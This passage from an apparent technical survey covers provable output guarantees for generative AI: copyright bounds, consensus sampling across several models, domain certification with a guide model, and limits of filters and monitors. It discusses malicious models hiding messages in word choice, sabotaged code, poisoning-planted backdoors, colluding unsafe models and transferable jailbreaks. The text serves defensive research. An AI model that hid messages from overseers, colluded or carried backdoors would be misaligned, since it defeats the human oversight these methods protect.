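At 1.5 nats per token, Anchored Decoding copied hardly more than the safe model and kept most of the risky model's quality. It solved 49% of programming problems, compared with 51% for the risky model and 2% for the safe one, and ran about 1.1 times slower than the risky model alone. Ippolito and colleagues' filter, which blocks verbatim runs, did worse. To remove three-quarters of the excess copying, it had to block runs as short as three tokens, and then only 37% of the claims were correct. A byte-level version of Anchored Decoding gave similar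 results for five pairs of models, including pairs with different tokenizers.

The theorem guarantees much less than these measurements suggest. Suppose the safe model gives each token of a protected passage a probability of 5%. Copying one such token with certainty uses 3 nats of the budget, so 300 nats are enough to copy 100 tokens. If the first half of an answer uses none of its budget, the system could copy a 100-token passage in the second half without exceeding the limit. The absence of near copies at this setting is therefore an experimental result and does not follow from the guarantee.

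A budget of 20 nats is stricter, but a limit on KL divergence is still only a limit on an average. It implies

P(E) ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/P_ref(E))

For a 50-token passage with the same 5% probability per token, the bound is about 14%. The researchers also describe a version that limits the maximum divergence instead of the average, and its bound for the same passage and budget is below 10⁻⁵⁶. They prefer to limit the average because infringement depends on the similarity of whole works, not on one very probable token. At a given level of copying, the maximum-divergence version was more fluent than the main version but less accurate about facts. With a budget of 20 nats, the main version's output was barely better than the safe model's.

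All of these bounds assume that the safe model had no access to the protected works. TinyComma's training data are public and don't include the test novels, but an openly licensed blog may still quote a famous passage. If the safe model has memorized the quotation, the budget does not stop the system from printing it. The choice of safe model also affects factual accuracy. A small model has learned few obscure facts, and the method treats a fact that only the risky model has learned much like a memorized sentence. In the biography test, accuracy recovered more slowly for little-known people than for famous ones as the budget grew. He and colleagues expect a more capable safe model to reduce this loss.

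## Copying over a whole session: clean-room protection

A near access-freeness (NAF) bound covers one answer to one prompt, but people often send many prompts, compare drafts and edit the result. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2026, revised from a 2025 conference paper), Cohen proves that NAF can fail when people use a model this way, and proposes a different guarantee that covers everything from the user's first prompt to the finished work.

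### Two ways NAF can permit copying

The CP algorithm gives each output the smaller of its probabilities under two models trained on separate data, then rescales the results. Cohen proves that with some training methods, CP is certain to return a work from the training data word for word when the prompt contains only the work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. For example, a request for rhyming advice about fear and loneliness could return all of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* if no other work in the data has the same ideas.

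Rescaling causes the failure. Suppose that on this prompt, the model trained on the book outputs it with probability 1, while the other model gives it a probability of 10⁻³⁰. The smaller of the two models' probabilities is zero for every other output, so rescaling raises the book's probability from 10⁻³⁰ to 1. The NAF theorem still holds, because k depends on the prompt and is about 100 bits here. CP-k, the version that discards suspicious outputs, would reject the book every time and never return an answer.

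A single limit on k for all prompts doesn't solve the problem. For any k above zero, Cohen constructs a model that stays within k bits of pure coin flips on every prompt, yet lets a user recover the entire training dataset with probability above 99%. The number of prompts needed grows only polynomially with dataset size and 1/k. Each answer can reveal a little about the data, and NAF doesn't limit the total. *The Access–Similarity Lens*, by Saha, Huang and colleagues, proves a similar result for recovering one particular work.

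These proofs show that the NAF definition permits copying, but they use training methods designed to fail, so ordinary NAF models may still give useful protection. The experimental evidence comes from a variant of CP-k, which Li, Shen and Kawaguchi tested on an image model in 2024 using prompts that contained nothing copyrightable. According to Cohen, the original caption of a training image produced an infringing image 0.40% of the time, or 13.64% when the testers kept the closest of many attempts. The variant accepts a fixed share of outputs instead of applying a fixed threshold, so the CP-k theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

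### Tainted training

Cohen calls a training method tainted if a single strategy for using its models can copy from any dataset. More exactly, there must be a user u such that, for every dataset D and every work w in D, u can take w's ideas, consult the model, and produce something substantially similar to a work in D with probability above 99%. Since no single user can know the works in every possible dataset, the copied expression must come from the model.

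A method that ignores its data and always returns the same model is not tainted. Two stories can share the same ideas but be worded so differently that no text is similar to both. A user who receives those ideas and that model can't tell which story was in the data. The user's result can resemble at most one of the stories more than half the time, so the user's strategy fails for at least one of them.

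Cohen argues that any meaningful copyright guarantee must exclude tainted training. NAF does not, since both of the constructions above are tainted.

### Bounding the finished work

Cohen represents the user as a procedure that starts with some outside knowledge, called aux, sends the model any number of prompts, and ends with one finished work z. For a given training method and dataset, the user's output distribution τ (tau) gives the probability that z falls in a set E:

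τ(E; aux) = Pr[z ∈ E]

The probability is over the randomness of training, of the model's answers and of the user's own choices.

The bound should cover this because a copyright owner will compare their work with what the user publishes. A novelist might combine and rewrite ideas from three answers into a chapter that resembles an existing book, even though no single answer did. She might also ask for fifty drafts and publish her favourite. If each draft independently has a 1% chance of being a copy, the chance that at least one is a copy is 39%. Her later prompts will depend on the earlier answers, so nobody can list them in advance and check k for each.

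No developer can keep τ small for every user, because someone can always ignore the model and type out a novel from memory. So a guarantee has to be limited to users who don't cause the copying themselves. Cohen calls them blameless users, and the hard part is defining them.

### Blameless users and clean training

Cohen's definition borrows from clean-room design, which companies use to build a product compatible with a competitor's. The engineers receive a description of what the competitor's product does but never see the product itself, so any similarity comes from independent work.

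The clean room for a model is a hypothetical setting in which the model is retrained on D without any item that stems from a copyrighted work c, including copies and derivative works. The same user's output distribution with this new model is τ₋c. Deciding what to delete requires a dependency graph, which records which works stem from which.

A user is β-blameless if, for every copyrighted work c and whatever the user's outside knowledge,

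τ₋c(works similar to c or to any copyrighted work outside the data; aux) ≤ β

A work is "outside the data" if nothing in D stems from it. The user's outside knowledge can include the protected text. In Cohen's example, Alice is writing a children's book and owns a copy of *Green Eggs and Ham*. She can still be blameless if she would almost never reproduce it while working with a model that hadn't been trained on it.

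A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user satisfies

τ(works similar to any copyrighted work; aux) ≤ κ

The user picks an acceptable risk κ (kappa) and then has to be careful enough to meet the corresponding β.

This definition excludes tainted training as long as the same ideas can be expressed in enough dissimilar ways. A user in the clean room who has only the ideas would have to guess the author's wording. Cohen proves that, for some dataset, this guess succeeds with probability at most β, so the user is blameless. With the real, tainted model, the same user copies more than 99% of the time.

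### What differential privacy proves

Differential privacy (DP) gives clean-room protection when the training data are golden, meaning that at most one item in the dataset stems from any given copyrighted work. A golden dataset could contain the cover of *Abbey Road* or one parody of it, but not both. It could contain any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, because the *Mona Lisa* is out of copyright.

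The proof is short. Let N be the number of copyrighted works from which something in D stems. For any one of them, deleting everything that stems from it removes a single item, so the real dataset and the clean-room dataset are neighbours. The whole session is post-processing of the trained model. DP therefore gives

τ(similar to c) ≤ e^ε · τ₋c(similar to c) + δ ≤ e^ε · β + δ

Adding this up over the N works gives N(e^ε · β + δ). For the other copyrighted works there is nothing to delete, so the real model and the clean-room model have the same distribution, and the user's chance of copying any of those works is at most β in total. Training is therefore (κ, β)-clean on golden datasets whenever

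κ ≥ (e^ε · N + 1)β + Nδ

The privacy unit has to be a whole work. VaultGemma's unit of 1,024 tokens would divide a typical novel into more than a hundred units, so the proof would not apply.

Cohen illustrates the formula with a wedding toast, where the writer might accept a 10% risk of copying, and a new Stephen King bestseller, where the acceptable risk might be one in a billion. If ε is 5 and there are 200,000 copyrighted works, the formula multiplies β by about 30 million.

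| | Accepted risk κ | Largest β if δ is zero | δ that uses up the whole risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding toast | 0.1 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Bestseller | 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The paper gives β as about 10⁻⁶ for the toast and 10⁻¹⁵ for the bestseller, but these values don't match its formula. A β of 10⁻⁶ would make the bound about 30, which is too high to rule anything out.

Since β and δ share the same allowance, both must be below the values in the table. If the toast writer splits the allowance evenly, β can be at most 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ and δ at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. A δ as small as VaultGemma's 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ would be within the toast's limit, but for the bestseller it would contribute 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 22,000 times the entire allowance.

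### The factor N

Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β of around 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. At 10⁻⁹, the toast writer's risk is at most 3%, ignoring δ. At 10⁻⁶, the bound exceeds 10% once the dataset involves more than about 670 copyrighted works. Even a β of 10⁻⁹ can't make the bound low enough for the bestseller, because the bound is already 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for a dataset with a single copyrighted work.

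Stronger privacy would help only a little. Lowering ε from 5 to zero reduces the factor from 30 million to 200,001. N remains in the factor because the definition of a blameless user limits the chance of copying each work in the data separately. A user who, one time in five, recites a work chosen at random from the 200,000 has a one-in-a-million chance of copying any particular work. He therefore counts as blameless with a β of 10⁻⁶, although he copies something 20% of the time.

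Cohen says the theorem is mostly of theoretical interest because of this factor, though further assumptions about similarity and ideas might improve it. The bound is much better for someone concerned about only one book, because the sum over N works drops out. This leaves e^ε · β + δ, which is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ plus δ when β is 10⁻⁹.

### Blamelessness that nobody can check

A user can't verify her own β. To show by testing, with 95% confidence, that it is below 3.4 × 10⁻⁹, she would have to produce roughly a billion works in the clean room without a single copy, and someone would have to judge each one for similarity. She would also need a clean-room model for every copyrighted work, and she doesn't have even one.

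Users may copy a work without meaning to. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) recounts how George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" had the same melody as the Chiffons' "He's So Fine", and a court found him liable for copying it subconsciously. Cohen wants the guarantee to apply only when the user hasn't caused the copying, consciously or subconsciously, but a songwriter can't know what she half remembers. Asked why users should be able to avoid such influence, Cohen admits, "I don't have a good answer", and appeals to the fact that people create original work every day despite constant exposure to other people's work.

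Saha and colleagues replace the assumption with a limit on what the user knows. They treat the protected work as a random draw from a set of possibilities, such as all images that fit a caption. If the best single guess would be similar enough to the work with probability q, DP limits any user's chance of reconstructing it to e^ε · q + δ, even if the user is trying to copy. This is essentially the extraction bound for secrets, applied to similar works as well as exact copies. If q is one in a million and ε is 5, the limit is about 0.015% plus δ. The bound does not cover Alice, who already owns the book, whereas Cohen's theorem does if she is blameless.

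Saha and colleagues also object that outsiders can't audit Cohen's guarantee or NAF, so a developer could overstate the protection. An attack that succeeds more often than their own bound allows would show that the developer's claim is false, but a failed attack wouldn't prove the claim.

### Golden data at scale

Building a golden dataset is harder than removing duplicates, and developers do even that imperfectly. Lee and colleagues cite supposedly deduplicated text collections in which some examples appeared more than 60,000 times. A golden dataset also can't contain two items that stem from the same outside work, so the developer has to know about works that aren't in the data. Whether one work stems from another is often a legal question with no clear answer.

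Fictional characters make this especially difficult. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren et al., 2026) points out that a new picture of Super Mario can infringe even if it doesn't resemble any particular training image, because copyright can protect the character itself. If every picture of Mario stems from the original character, a golden dataset can include only one of them.

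Cohen considers both DP and golden data infeasible for training large general-purpose models from scratch. Fine-tuning is more promising, since a developer could commission or license tens of thousands of works and require the supplier to record where each one came from. If some of the data turn out not to be golden, the guarantee still holds for each work that meets the condition. As with any DP fine-tuning, the guarantee doesn't cover works the original model had already memorized.

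Saha and colleagues found that DP fine-tuning made reconstruction attacks on Llama 2 7B and the image generator Stable Diffusion much less successful, with some loss of quality. At an ε of 5, the fluency of the language model's stories fell from 3.86 to 3.58 out of 5. The attacks also did worse at an ε of 50, but the theoretical factor there is about 5 × 10²¹, so the theorem doesn't explain the measured protection. The study's δ of 10⁻⁵ would add 0.1, the toast writer's entire allowance, to Cohen's bound for a dataset with 10,000 copyrighted works.

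### Too strict and too lenient

*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran) argues that formal guarantees of this kind don't match copyright law. The guarantees are too strict because they limit influence that the law allows. Anyone may use works in the public domain and take facts, ideas and methods from protected ones. A US court allowed Universal's film about a quarrel between a Jewish and an Irish father whose children marry, although a play had already told that story. The law also permits some copying of protected expression, as when the rap group 2 Live Crew parodied Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman".

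The same guarantees can be too lenient when other works in the training data contain a protected work's expression. Andy Warhol based a series of portraits of Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits could infringe Goldsmith's copyright even if the photograph was never in its training data. Deleting only the photograph would therefore leave an unsafe reference model.

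Cohen agrees with both criticisms but denies that anyone proposed to replace copyright law with a formula. The aim is to find conditions sufficient to prevent copying. These can start out too strict and be improved later, but they can't be too lenient, because then they wouldn't prevent copying. Cohen's definitions deal with the Warhol problem by deleting everything that stems from the photograph, including the portraits. This answers the objection in theory, but someone still has to build the dependency graph.

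NAF can remain strict even if a developer lets the reference model for a song learn from the song and write lawful parodies of it. NAF also compares the deployed model with the reference models for all other works. If one of those has never learned from the song, it will hardly ever produce the parody, so the deployed model can't produce it often either.

In their newer paper with Haviv, the four critics argue that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. News reports and standard product photos have "thin" protection, which covers only near-identical copies. Novels and well-developed characters have "thick" protection, which extends to paraphrases and new scenes. Thicker protection also makes Cohen's guarantee harder to meet, because when more outputs count as similar to a work, it is harder for a user to keep β small. But the two sides overlap. Haviv and colleagues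 would test a suspicious output by asking whether something similar would have arisen without access to the original, and Cohen's clean-room definition relies on the same comparison.

### Whether the comparison is a legal defence

Lee and colleagues make a sharper objection to NAF. Independent creation is lawful, so a poet who had never read Keats could write "Ode on a Grecian Urn" again and own the copyright in the new version. But someone who copied a poem can't escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied the same words from another source. Likewise, a developer whose model trained on a novel and reproduced it can't defend itself in court by showing that a model trained without the novel might have produced the same text.

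Cohen concedes that the defence fails once an output is substantially similar to a training work, because the defendant had access to that work through the model. The hypothetical model is then irrelevant. The theorem can protect the defendant only by making similar outputs, and therefore disputes, less frequent.

This also applies to clean-room protection. Direct infringement doesn't require intent or knowledge, so a careful user who copies by bad luck may still be liable. Cohen thinks that can be unjust, because users have no reliable way to check whether an output infringes. He proposes that the provider cover the cost in some cases. A bound on outputs also doesn't settle whether the model itself is an unlawful copy of its training data. A German court accepted that view in a case against OpenAI.

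## Guarantees relative to trusted models

A near access-freeness bound compares the deployed model with one that never saw a particular work. The proof works with any reference model, so the reference can also be a model trusted for another reason. Anchored Decoding, for example, used a small model trained only on openly licensed text. For harms other than copying, an operator might trust most of a group of separately built models, or a small model trained on only one subject.

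### Consensus sampling

Some harmful outputs look harmless. A program can have a hidden security flaw, and a picture of a cat can carry a secret message in its pixels. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) cites proofs that no inspector, however capable, can reliably detect every harm of this kind. Its method, which extends the CP algorithm for copyright, compares the probabilities that several models give to the output instead of inspecting the output for harm.

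The operator has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which ones. For each prompt, the software takes these steps:

1. It picks one of the k models at random and draws an output y from it.
2. It computes the probability that each of the k models gives to y. It then accepts y with a probability equal to the mean of the s smallest of these numbers, divided by the mean of all k.
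3. If it rejects y, it starts again. After R rejections it abstains, which means that it returns no answer.

Suppose two of three models are safe, so k is 3 and s is 2. When asked for a piece of code, each safe model writes a sabotaged program with probability one in a million and otherwise writes one of two good programs. The third model is malicious and always writes the sabotaged program.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean of the two smallest | Mean of all three | Chance of acceptance |
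|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.333 | 30% |
| Program B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.333 | 30% |
| Sabotaged program | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.333 | 0.0003% |

The software draws the sabotaged program in a third of the rounds but almost never accepts it, because only one model is at all likely to write it.

### The risk bound and the abstention rate

Write f(y) for the mean of all k probabilities and g(y) for the mean of the s smallest. The software draws y with probability f(y) and accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y), so the chance that a given round returns y is

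f(y) · g(y)/f(y) = g(y)

Over R rounds, the chance of returning y is therefore at most R · g(y). No group of s models can have a lower mean than the s smallest values, so g(y) is at most the mean probability that any chosen group S gives to y. Summing over the outputs in an unwanted set U gives

P(U) ≤ R · (mean of p_i(U) over the models in S)

The inequality holds for every group of s models, including the safest s, so the risk is at most R times the average risk of those s models. Kalai and colleagues call this property R-robustness. It holds for every prompt and every set of unwanted outputs, and nobody has to know which models are safe or which outputs are in the set.

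The chance that one round returns any answer at all is the sum of g(y) over all outputs, which Kalai and colleagues call Z. The software abstains if all R rounds fail, so

P(abstain) = (1 − Z)^R

In the example, Z is 0.1 + 0.1 + 10⁻⁶, or about 0.2. With R set to 20, the risk is at most 20 × 10⁻⁶, or 2 in 100,000, and the software abstains about 1.2% of the time (0.8²⁰).

The exact risk in this example is lower, at about 4.9 in a million. Later rounds happen only if earlier ones fail, so the true factor is (1 − (1 − Z)^R)/Z, which can't exceed 1/Z however large R is. Kalai and colleagues prove that no method that always answers can guarantee a factor below 1/Z. The bound with R is useful because it holds even on prompts where Z is unknown or tiny.

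If the operator sets s equal to k, the software accepts every draw and returns the answer of a randomly chosen model. If s is 1, only one model has to be safe, but a single malicious model can force the software to abstain every time by giving zero probability to everything the others produce. To limit abstention, more than half of the models must be safe and their likely answers must overlap.

These guarantees assume that the software has access to each model's true probabilities. Kalai and colleagues note that the software can check that the next-token probabilities add up to 1, but the theorem would not cover a model that could misreport them. Many commercial models don't provide their probabilities at all.

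### Hidden messages

A malicious model might send information to an accomplice through its choice of words. For example, the first letters of ten sentences could spell out a ten-letter password. If the first letters in a safe model's text were random and equally likely, they would spell out the password with a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. With R = 20, consensus sampling would then return a text that encodes the password this way with a probability of at most 1.4 × 10⁻¹³.

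A malicious model could settle for a shorter message, so Kalai and colleagues also limit the amount of information. They show that an equivalent procedure would give exactly the same distribution of answers. It draws R candidates from the safe models alone, and the untrusted models influence only which candidate it returns, or whether it returns none. That leaves R + 1 possibilities, so the untrusted models can add at most

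log₂(R + 1) bits

to an answer. For an R of 20 this is about 4.4 bits, slightly less than it takes to specify one letter of the alphabet. The limit applies to each answer separately, so a longer message could still get through over many prompts.

### Overlap between models as a cost

As in the CP algorithm, the overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. In the three-model example, the safe models overlap by 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Kalai and colleagues prove that if two of three models are safe, Z is at least half their overlap, whatever the third model does. The malicious model in the example produces this worst case by giving both good programs a probability of zero.

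Long answers are the main difficulty, as they are for CP. If the safe models overlap by 90% at every token, their overlap over 200 tokens can be as low as about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. With that little overlap and an uncooperative third model, software with an R of 20 almost always abstains. Reducing abstention to 1% would require an R of about 13 billion. Multiplying that by a risk of one in a million gives a bound far above 1.

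Real models may do better than this, because some differences don't accumulate. Kalai and colleagues give the example of punctuation. Two models may prefer different conventions, but a good model that has started with one will probably continue with it, so the disagreement reduces the overlap only once, rather than at every comma. They still describe low overlap as a central limitation, and mostly leave increasing it to future work.

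Short answers are the easiest case, because models that answer yes or no have a large overlap whenever they mostly agree, and a chemical formula leaves little room for differences in wording. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest steering every model towards a common style set by a small, trusted model. For example, the large models could write short hints for the small one or check its finished answers. The operator can also multiply every acceptance probability by 2^L (capped at 1). This makes abstention much rarer, but it also multiplies the risk bound by 2^L and raises the limit on hidden information by L bits.

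The method also discards answers that only one model would produce, and one of those may be the best. Kalai and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since the only model that produces the best answer could also be the malicious one. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardised. It seemed to be the most elegant design available but turned out to contain a backdoor planted by the US National Security Agency.

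### Reliable Consensus Sampling

Because an assistant that often returns nothing is of little use, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, a version that always answers. It runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected candidates. If every round fails, it takes the s candidates that had the highest chance of acceptance. It scores each one by adding up the f highest probabilities that the models assign to it, where f is the number of models the operator assumes may be unsafe, and returns the candidate with the highest score.

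The new risk bound has an extra term:

P(U) ≤ R · (mean risk of the safest s models) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ(U)

Here ρ(U) is the probability that this last step returns an unwanted output. In the three-model example, (1 − Z)^R is 1.2%, so the extra term could be as large as 0.012, nearly 600 times the original bound. It is negligible there because the good programs are much more likely to be accepted than the sabotaged one and nearly always fill both places on the shortlist.

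The last step is far more dangerous when the safe models disagree. Suppose model 1 nearly always writes program A and never B, while model 2 nearly always writes B and never A, and everything else stays the same. Programs A and B now have no chance of acceptance, while the sabotaged program still has a chance of 3 in a million, so it tops the shortlist. It also has the highest total in the final comparison. Reliable Consensus Sampling then returns the sabotaged program more than 99.9% of the time, whereas the original method would almost always abstain. The proof in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats the extra term as negligible because Z is above zero and R can grow. But the term is small only if R is large compared with 1/Z, and R isn't that large on a prompt like this one.

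Cui and colleagues tested both methods with simulated groups of models. They took the safe models' probabilities from small Qwen language models on two collections of harmful requests, and distorted those probabilities to represent unsafe models. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with an answer from a safe model, an answer from an unsafe model, or no answer.

| | Original: safe | Original: unsafe | Original: no answer | Reliable: safe | Reliable: unsafe |
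|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half the models unsafe | 20.4 | 7.8 | 71.8 | 82.9 | 17.1 |
| About half unsafe | 15.8 | 11.7 | 72.5 | 81.5 | 18.5 |
| Unsafe models collude | 1.5 | 15.6 | 83.0 | 67.9 | 32.1 |

Cui and colleagues report a fivefold improvement in safety, but their "safe rate" counts every abstention as a failure. The new method returned about twice as many answers from unsafe models as the original did, though these made up a smaller share of its answers. When the unsafe models colluded, they supplied 32% of the new method's answers and over 90% of the few answers the original method gave.

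These figures record which model wrote each answer, not whether the answer was harmful, so they don't test the risk bound. Consensus sampling is meant to accept a malicious model's answer if the safe models could easily have written it too.

### Domain certification

A company that deploys a chatbot for one purpose can get a trusted model more simply, by training a small model only on text relevant to that purpose. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, consider a health chatbot that refuses to help with tax fraud until a user adds a string of odd symbols to the request. They limit such answers with a guide model, G, a small language model trained from scratch on medical text alone. G was not trained on text about tax fraud, so it assigns a very low probability to coherent text on the subject.

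The software uses the same kind of test as CP-k, the copyright algorithm that discards suspicious outputs. It returns an answer y of N tokens, drawn from the large model L for a prompt x, only if

log₂( L(y | x) / G(y) ) ≤ k · N

where k is now a threshold in bits per token. The software makes at most T draws and then abstains. The guide model scores the answer without seeing the prompt, so the user can't influence its score for a given text.

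The proof takes two steps. If y fails the test, the software never returns it. If y passes, L gives it a probability of at most 2^(kN) · G(y), and the software has at most T chances to draw it. So for every prompt x,

P(y | x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

For a 20-token answer with k = 5 and T = 1, if the guide model gives each token a probability of 1 in 128, the limit on the whole answer's probability is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. If it gives each token a probability of 1 in 16, as it might for ordinary medical prose, the limit exceeds 1 and doesn't restrict the answer.

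Emde and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants the model to write "The cow drinks milk". Telling the model to repeat this sentence makes the sentence very probable, which raises the ratio of the model's probability to the guide's, so the software rejects it. To get the sentence past the test, the attacker has to find a prompt that makes the model less likely to write it.

The certificate covers one exact text at a time, but there are astronomically many ways to explain tax fraud. Emde and colleagues say that adding up the limits for all forbidden texts is intractable. If the threshold were fixed at K bits for answers of any length, the sum would be simple, because the chance of any forbidden answer would be at most T · 2^K times the guide model's chance of writing one. But their threshold grows with length, since a fixed one would reject too many long answers. For answers of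 up to 100 tokens with k at 5, the factor is as high as 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. Emde and colleagues instead report the highest limit for any single text in a test set of off-topic answers.

### Measured limits and refusals

Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions, each time choosing k so that the software refused 10% of suitable answers. The limit was then below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the off-topic texts, whatever the prompt. In the medical test, with Llama 3 8B as the large model, the median limit was about 10²⁴ times lower than the probability Llama gave the same text in reply to an ordinary prompt.

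The results were less clear-cut for off-topic answers that Llama wrote itself. At the same 10% refusal rate, at least a tenth of these passed the test.

To keep the probability of producing each off-topic text in the medical test set below 10⁻⁵, the system had to refuse 15% of suitable answers. Llama alone scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Emde and colleagues then counted a question as correct only if the system would also have let the right answer through. The score fell to 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰. On medical questions from MMLU, a broader exam, the system scored 14.1% with the stricter limit. The guide model was trained on PubMedQA material, which may explain much of the difference between the two tests.

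Allowing five draws instead of one roughly halved unnecessary refusals for most thresholds and made the limit only five times weaker. A better guide model might also help, since the smallest guide, with 27 million parameters, did clearly worse than those with 60 million and 184 million.

The guide model doesn't take the question as input, so it can't check whether an answer fits. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that correctly answers "Once a year" when asked how often to file a return. The same answer would pass the test if the question were how often to shower. The guide also captures little of a sentence's meaning and often can't distinguish it from its opposite, so a medical chatbot could give dangerously wrong advice without leaving its permitted subject.

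### Risks that the models share

Consensus sampling suits harms that a safe model would almost never cause. In a talk with the same title as the paper, *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai (2025) gives hidden messages, sabotaged code and backdoors as examples. A backdoor makes a model misbehave when a prompt contains a secret trigger. With three models and s set to 2, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in at least two of them, because a single backdoored model can't raise the risk above R times that of the other two.

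This kind of guarantee is poorly suited to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, because many of them work on models from different companies. In his talk, Kalai suggested that a jailbreak might work on a model perhaps 5% of the time. With R at 20, the risk bound would then be 100%. Stronger models may resist more attacks, but the bound is useful only if the safest s models resist almost all of them on the same prompt.

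Even a backdoor may not be confined to a minority of the models. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant one. If those documents are on public websites, every developer who collects training data from the web may pick them up. Models trained on different data by different teams are less likely to share faults, but they are also less likely to overlap enough for consensus sampling to return an answer.

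Some harms don't correspond to any set of forbidden outputs. Kalai and colleagues mention disparities between social groups. If a model recommends higher salaries to men than to equally qualified women, each recommendation may look reasonable by itself, and the harm appears only when someone compares many answers.

The bound also gives no protection against a dangerous ability that all the models share. If every model in the group will explain how to make a nerve agent when asked in the right way, the average risk of the safest s models is high, and so is R times that average. A guide model trained only on customer questions about train tickets would give any such explanation a tiny probability, so domain certification can limit the probability of each specific text in a ticketing chatbot. But a general assistant would need a guide that had learned about almost every subject, including chemistry,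 and that guide would give dangerous chemistry a higher probability too.

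## Rules, filters and tested failure rates

If an operator can write down exactly which outputs are unwanted, a filter can check each prompt or output against that rule without a trusted model for comparison. A perfect filter is possible for only some rules. For the rest, the developer has to rely on testing.

### When a perfect filter exists

A perfect filter blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Meeting just one of these requirements is easy, since a filter can block everything or pass everything. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that if a model can produce any finite string, a perfect filter exists if and only if the rule is decidable. A rule is decidable if some algorithm can take any string and always finish with the right answer about whether the rule forbids it.

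If an algorithm can decide whether the rule forbids a string, a filter can run that algorithm. Conversely, suppose someone has a perfect filter and wants to know whether the rule forbids a string w. They run the model on one combination of prompt and random seed after another until it outputs w, which must happen eventually because the model can produce any string. They then give w and the prompt that produced it to the filter. The filter blocks w exactly when the rule forbids it, so the search and the filter together decide the rule.

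If the rule is undecidable, every filter is wrong about infinitely many outputs. If a filter were wrong about only finitely many, a table could correct those errors, and the filter and table together would decide the rule. A filter that lets nothing forbidden through must therefore block infinitely many permitted outputs. Amer and colleagues prove that any filter that makes random choices is still wrong with probability at least one half on some output.

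A list of banned phrases is a decidable rule, and a simple program can enforce it by reading the text once. The rule can account for some context, for example by banning a word unless a specific word follows it immediately.

A rule against programs that would delete the user's files is undecidable. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M silently and then deletes the files if M finishes. The new program breaks the rule exactly when M finishes, so a perfect filter could tell whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. A rule against false statements of arithmetic is also undecidable, but a rule that covers only statements about addition is decidable.

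### What the theorem leaves open

Deployed language models stop at a maximum length, so they can produce only finitely many outputs and the theorem doesn't apply to them. In principle, a table of all the forbidden outputs would then be a perfect filter, though it would usually be far too large to store. If the rule is undecidable, no single algorithm can produce the right table for every length limit, but it may still be possible to find the table for one particular limit.

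The theorem also doesn't show how often a filter makes mistakes in practice. For any rule and any fixed distribution of outputs, Amer and colleagues describe a filter that never passes a forbidden output and blocks permitted ones as rarely as one likes. It passes only the permitted strings in a finite set that accounts for nearly all of the probability. Building it requires knowing which strings in the set are permitted, and no general method can determine this for an undecidable rule.

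According to Amer and colleagues, when a requirement forbids a system from ever producing outputs with a certain meaning or effect, usually no output filter can meet it exactly. They recommend that people who write requirements instead state a tolerated error rate, along with the kind of use and the kind of attacker it assumes. They also warn that wrongly blocking an answer can do harm, because the answer might have contained a warning or a remedy.

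### Stopping actions instead of judging text

A filter has to predict what a program will do from its text, whereas a monitor watches the program run and can stop it before its next action. If the rule forbids a listed set of actions, the monitor can be exact, because it only has to compare each action with the list. In the file-deletion example, the monitor doesn't need to know whether M will ever finish. If M finishes, the monitor stops the deletion, and if M never finishes, the program never attempts it.

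This works only if the monitor sees every action, can stop each one in time, and has a list of forbidden actions made in advance. A company can list "transfer money" or "delete a backup", but much of the harm that worries people passes through ordinary actions. Sending an email is normally harmless, but not if it contains instructions for making a nerve agent. If the rule forbids delivering certain texts, the monitor has to judge each text before delivery, and Amer and colleagues show that it can't be exact when the rule is undecidable. Their analysis doesn't cover harm that someone assembles from several permitted answers.

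### Constraints during generation

Software can also steer a model while it generates, so that the finished output obeys the rule. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) does this for diffusion models, which refine random noise step by step into an image or a plan for a robot's movements. The rule is a formula h that scores each output x, and x is permitted if h(x) is at least zero.

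Random noise nearly always breaks the rule, so the method starts with a relaxed score:

relaxed score = h(x) + a(t)

The allowance a(t) is large enough at the start to make the noise acceptable, and it shrinks to zero by the last step. At each step, the software draws the random noise for that step, works out where the model would go next, and adds the smallest correction that satisfies

next relaxed score ≥ (1 − c) · current relaxed score

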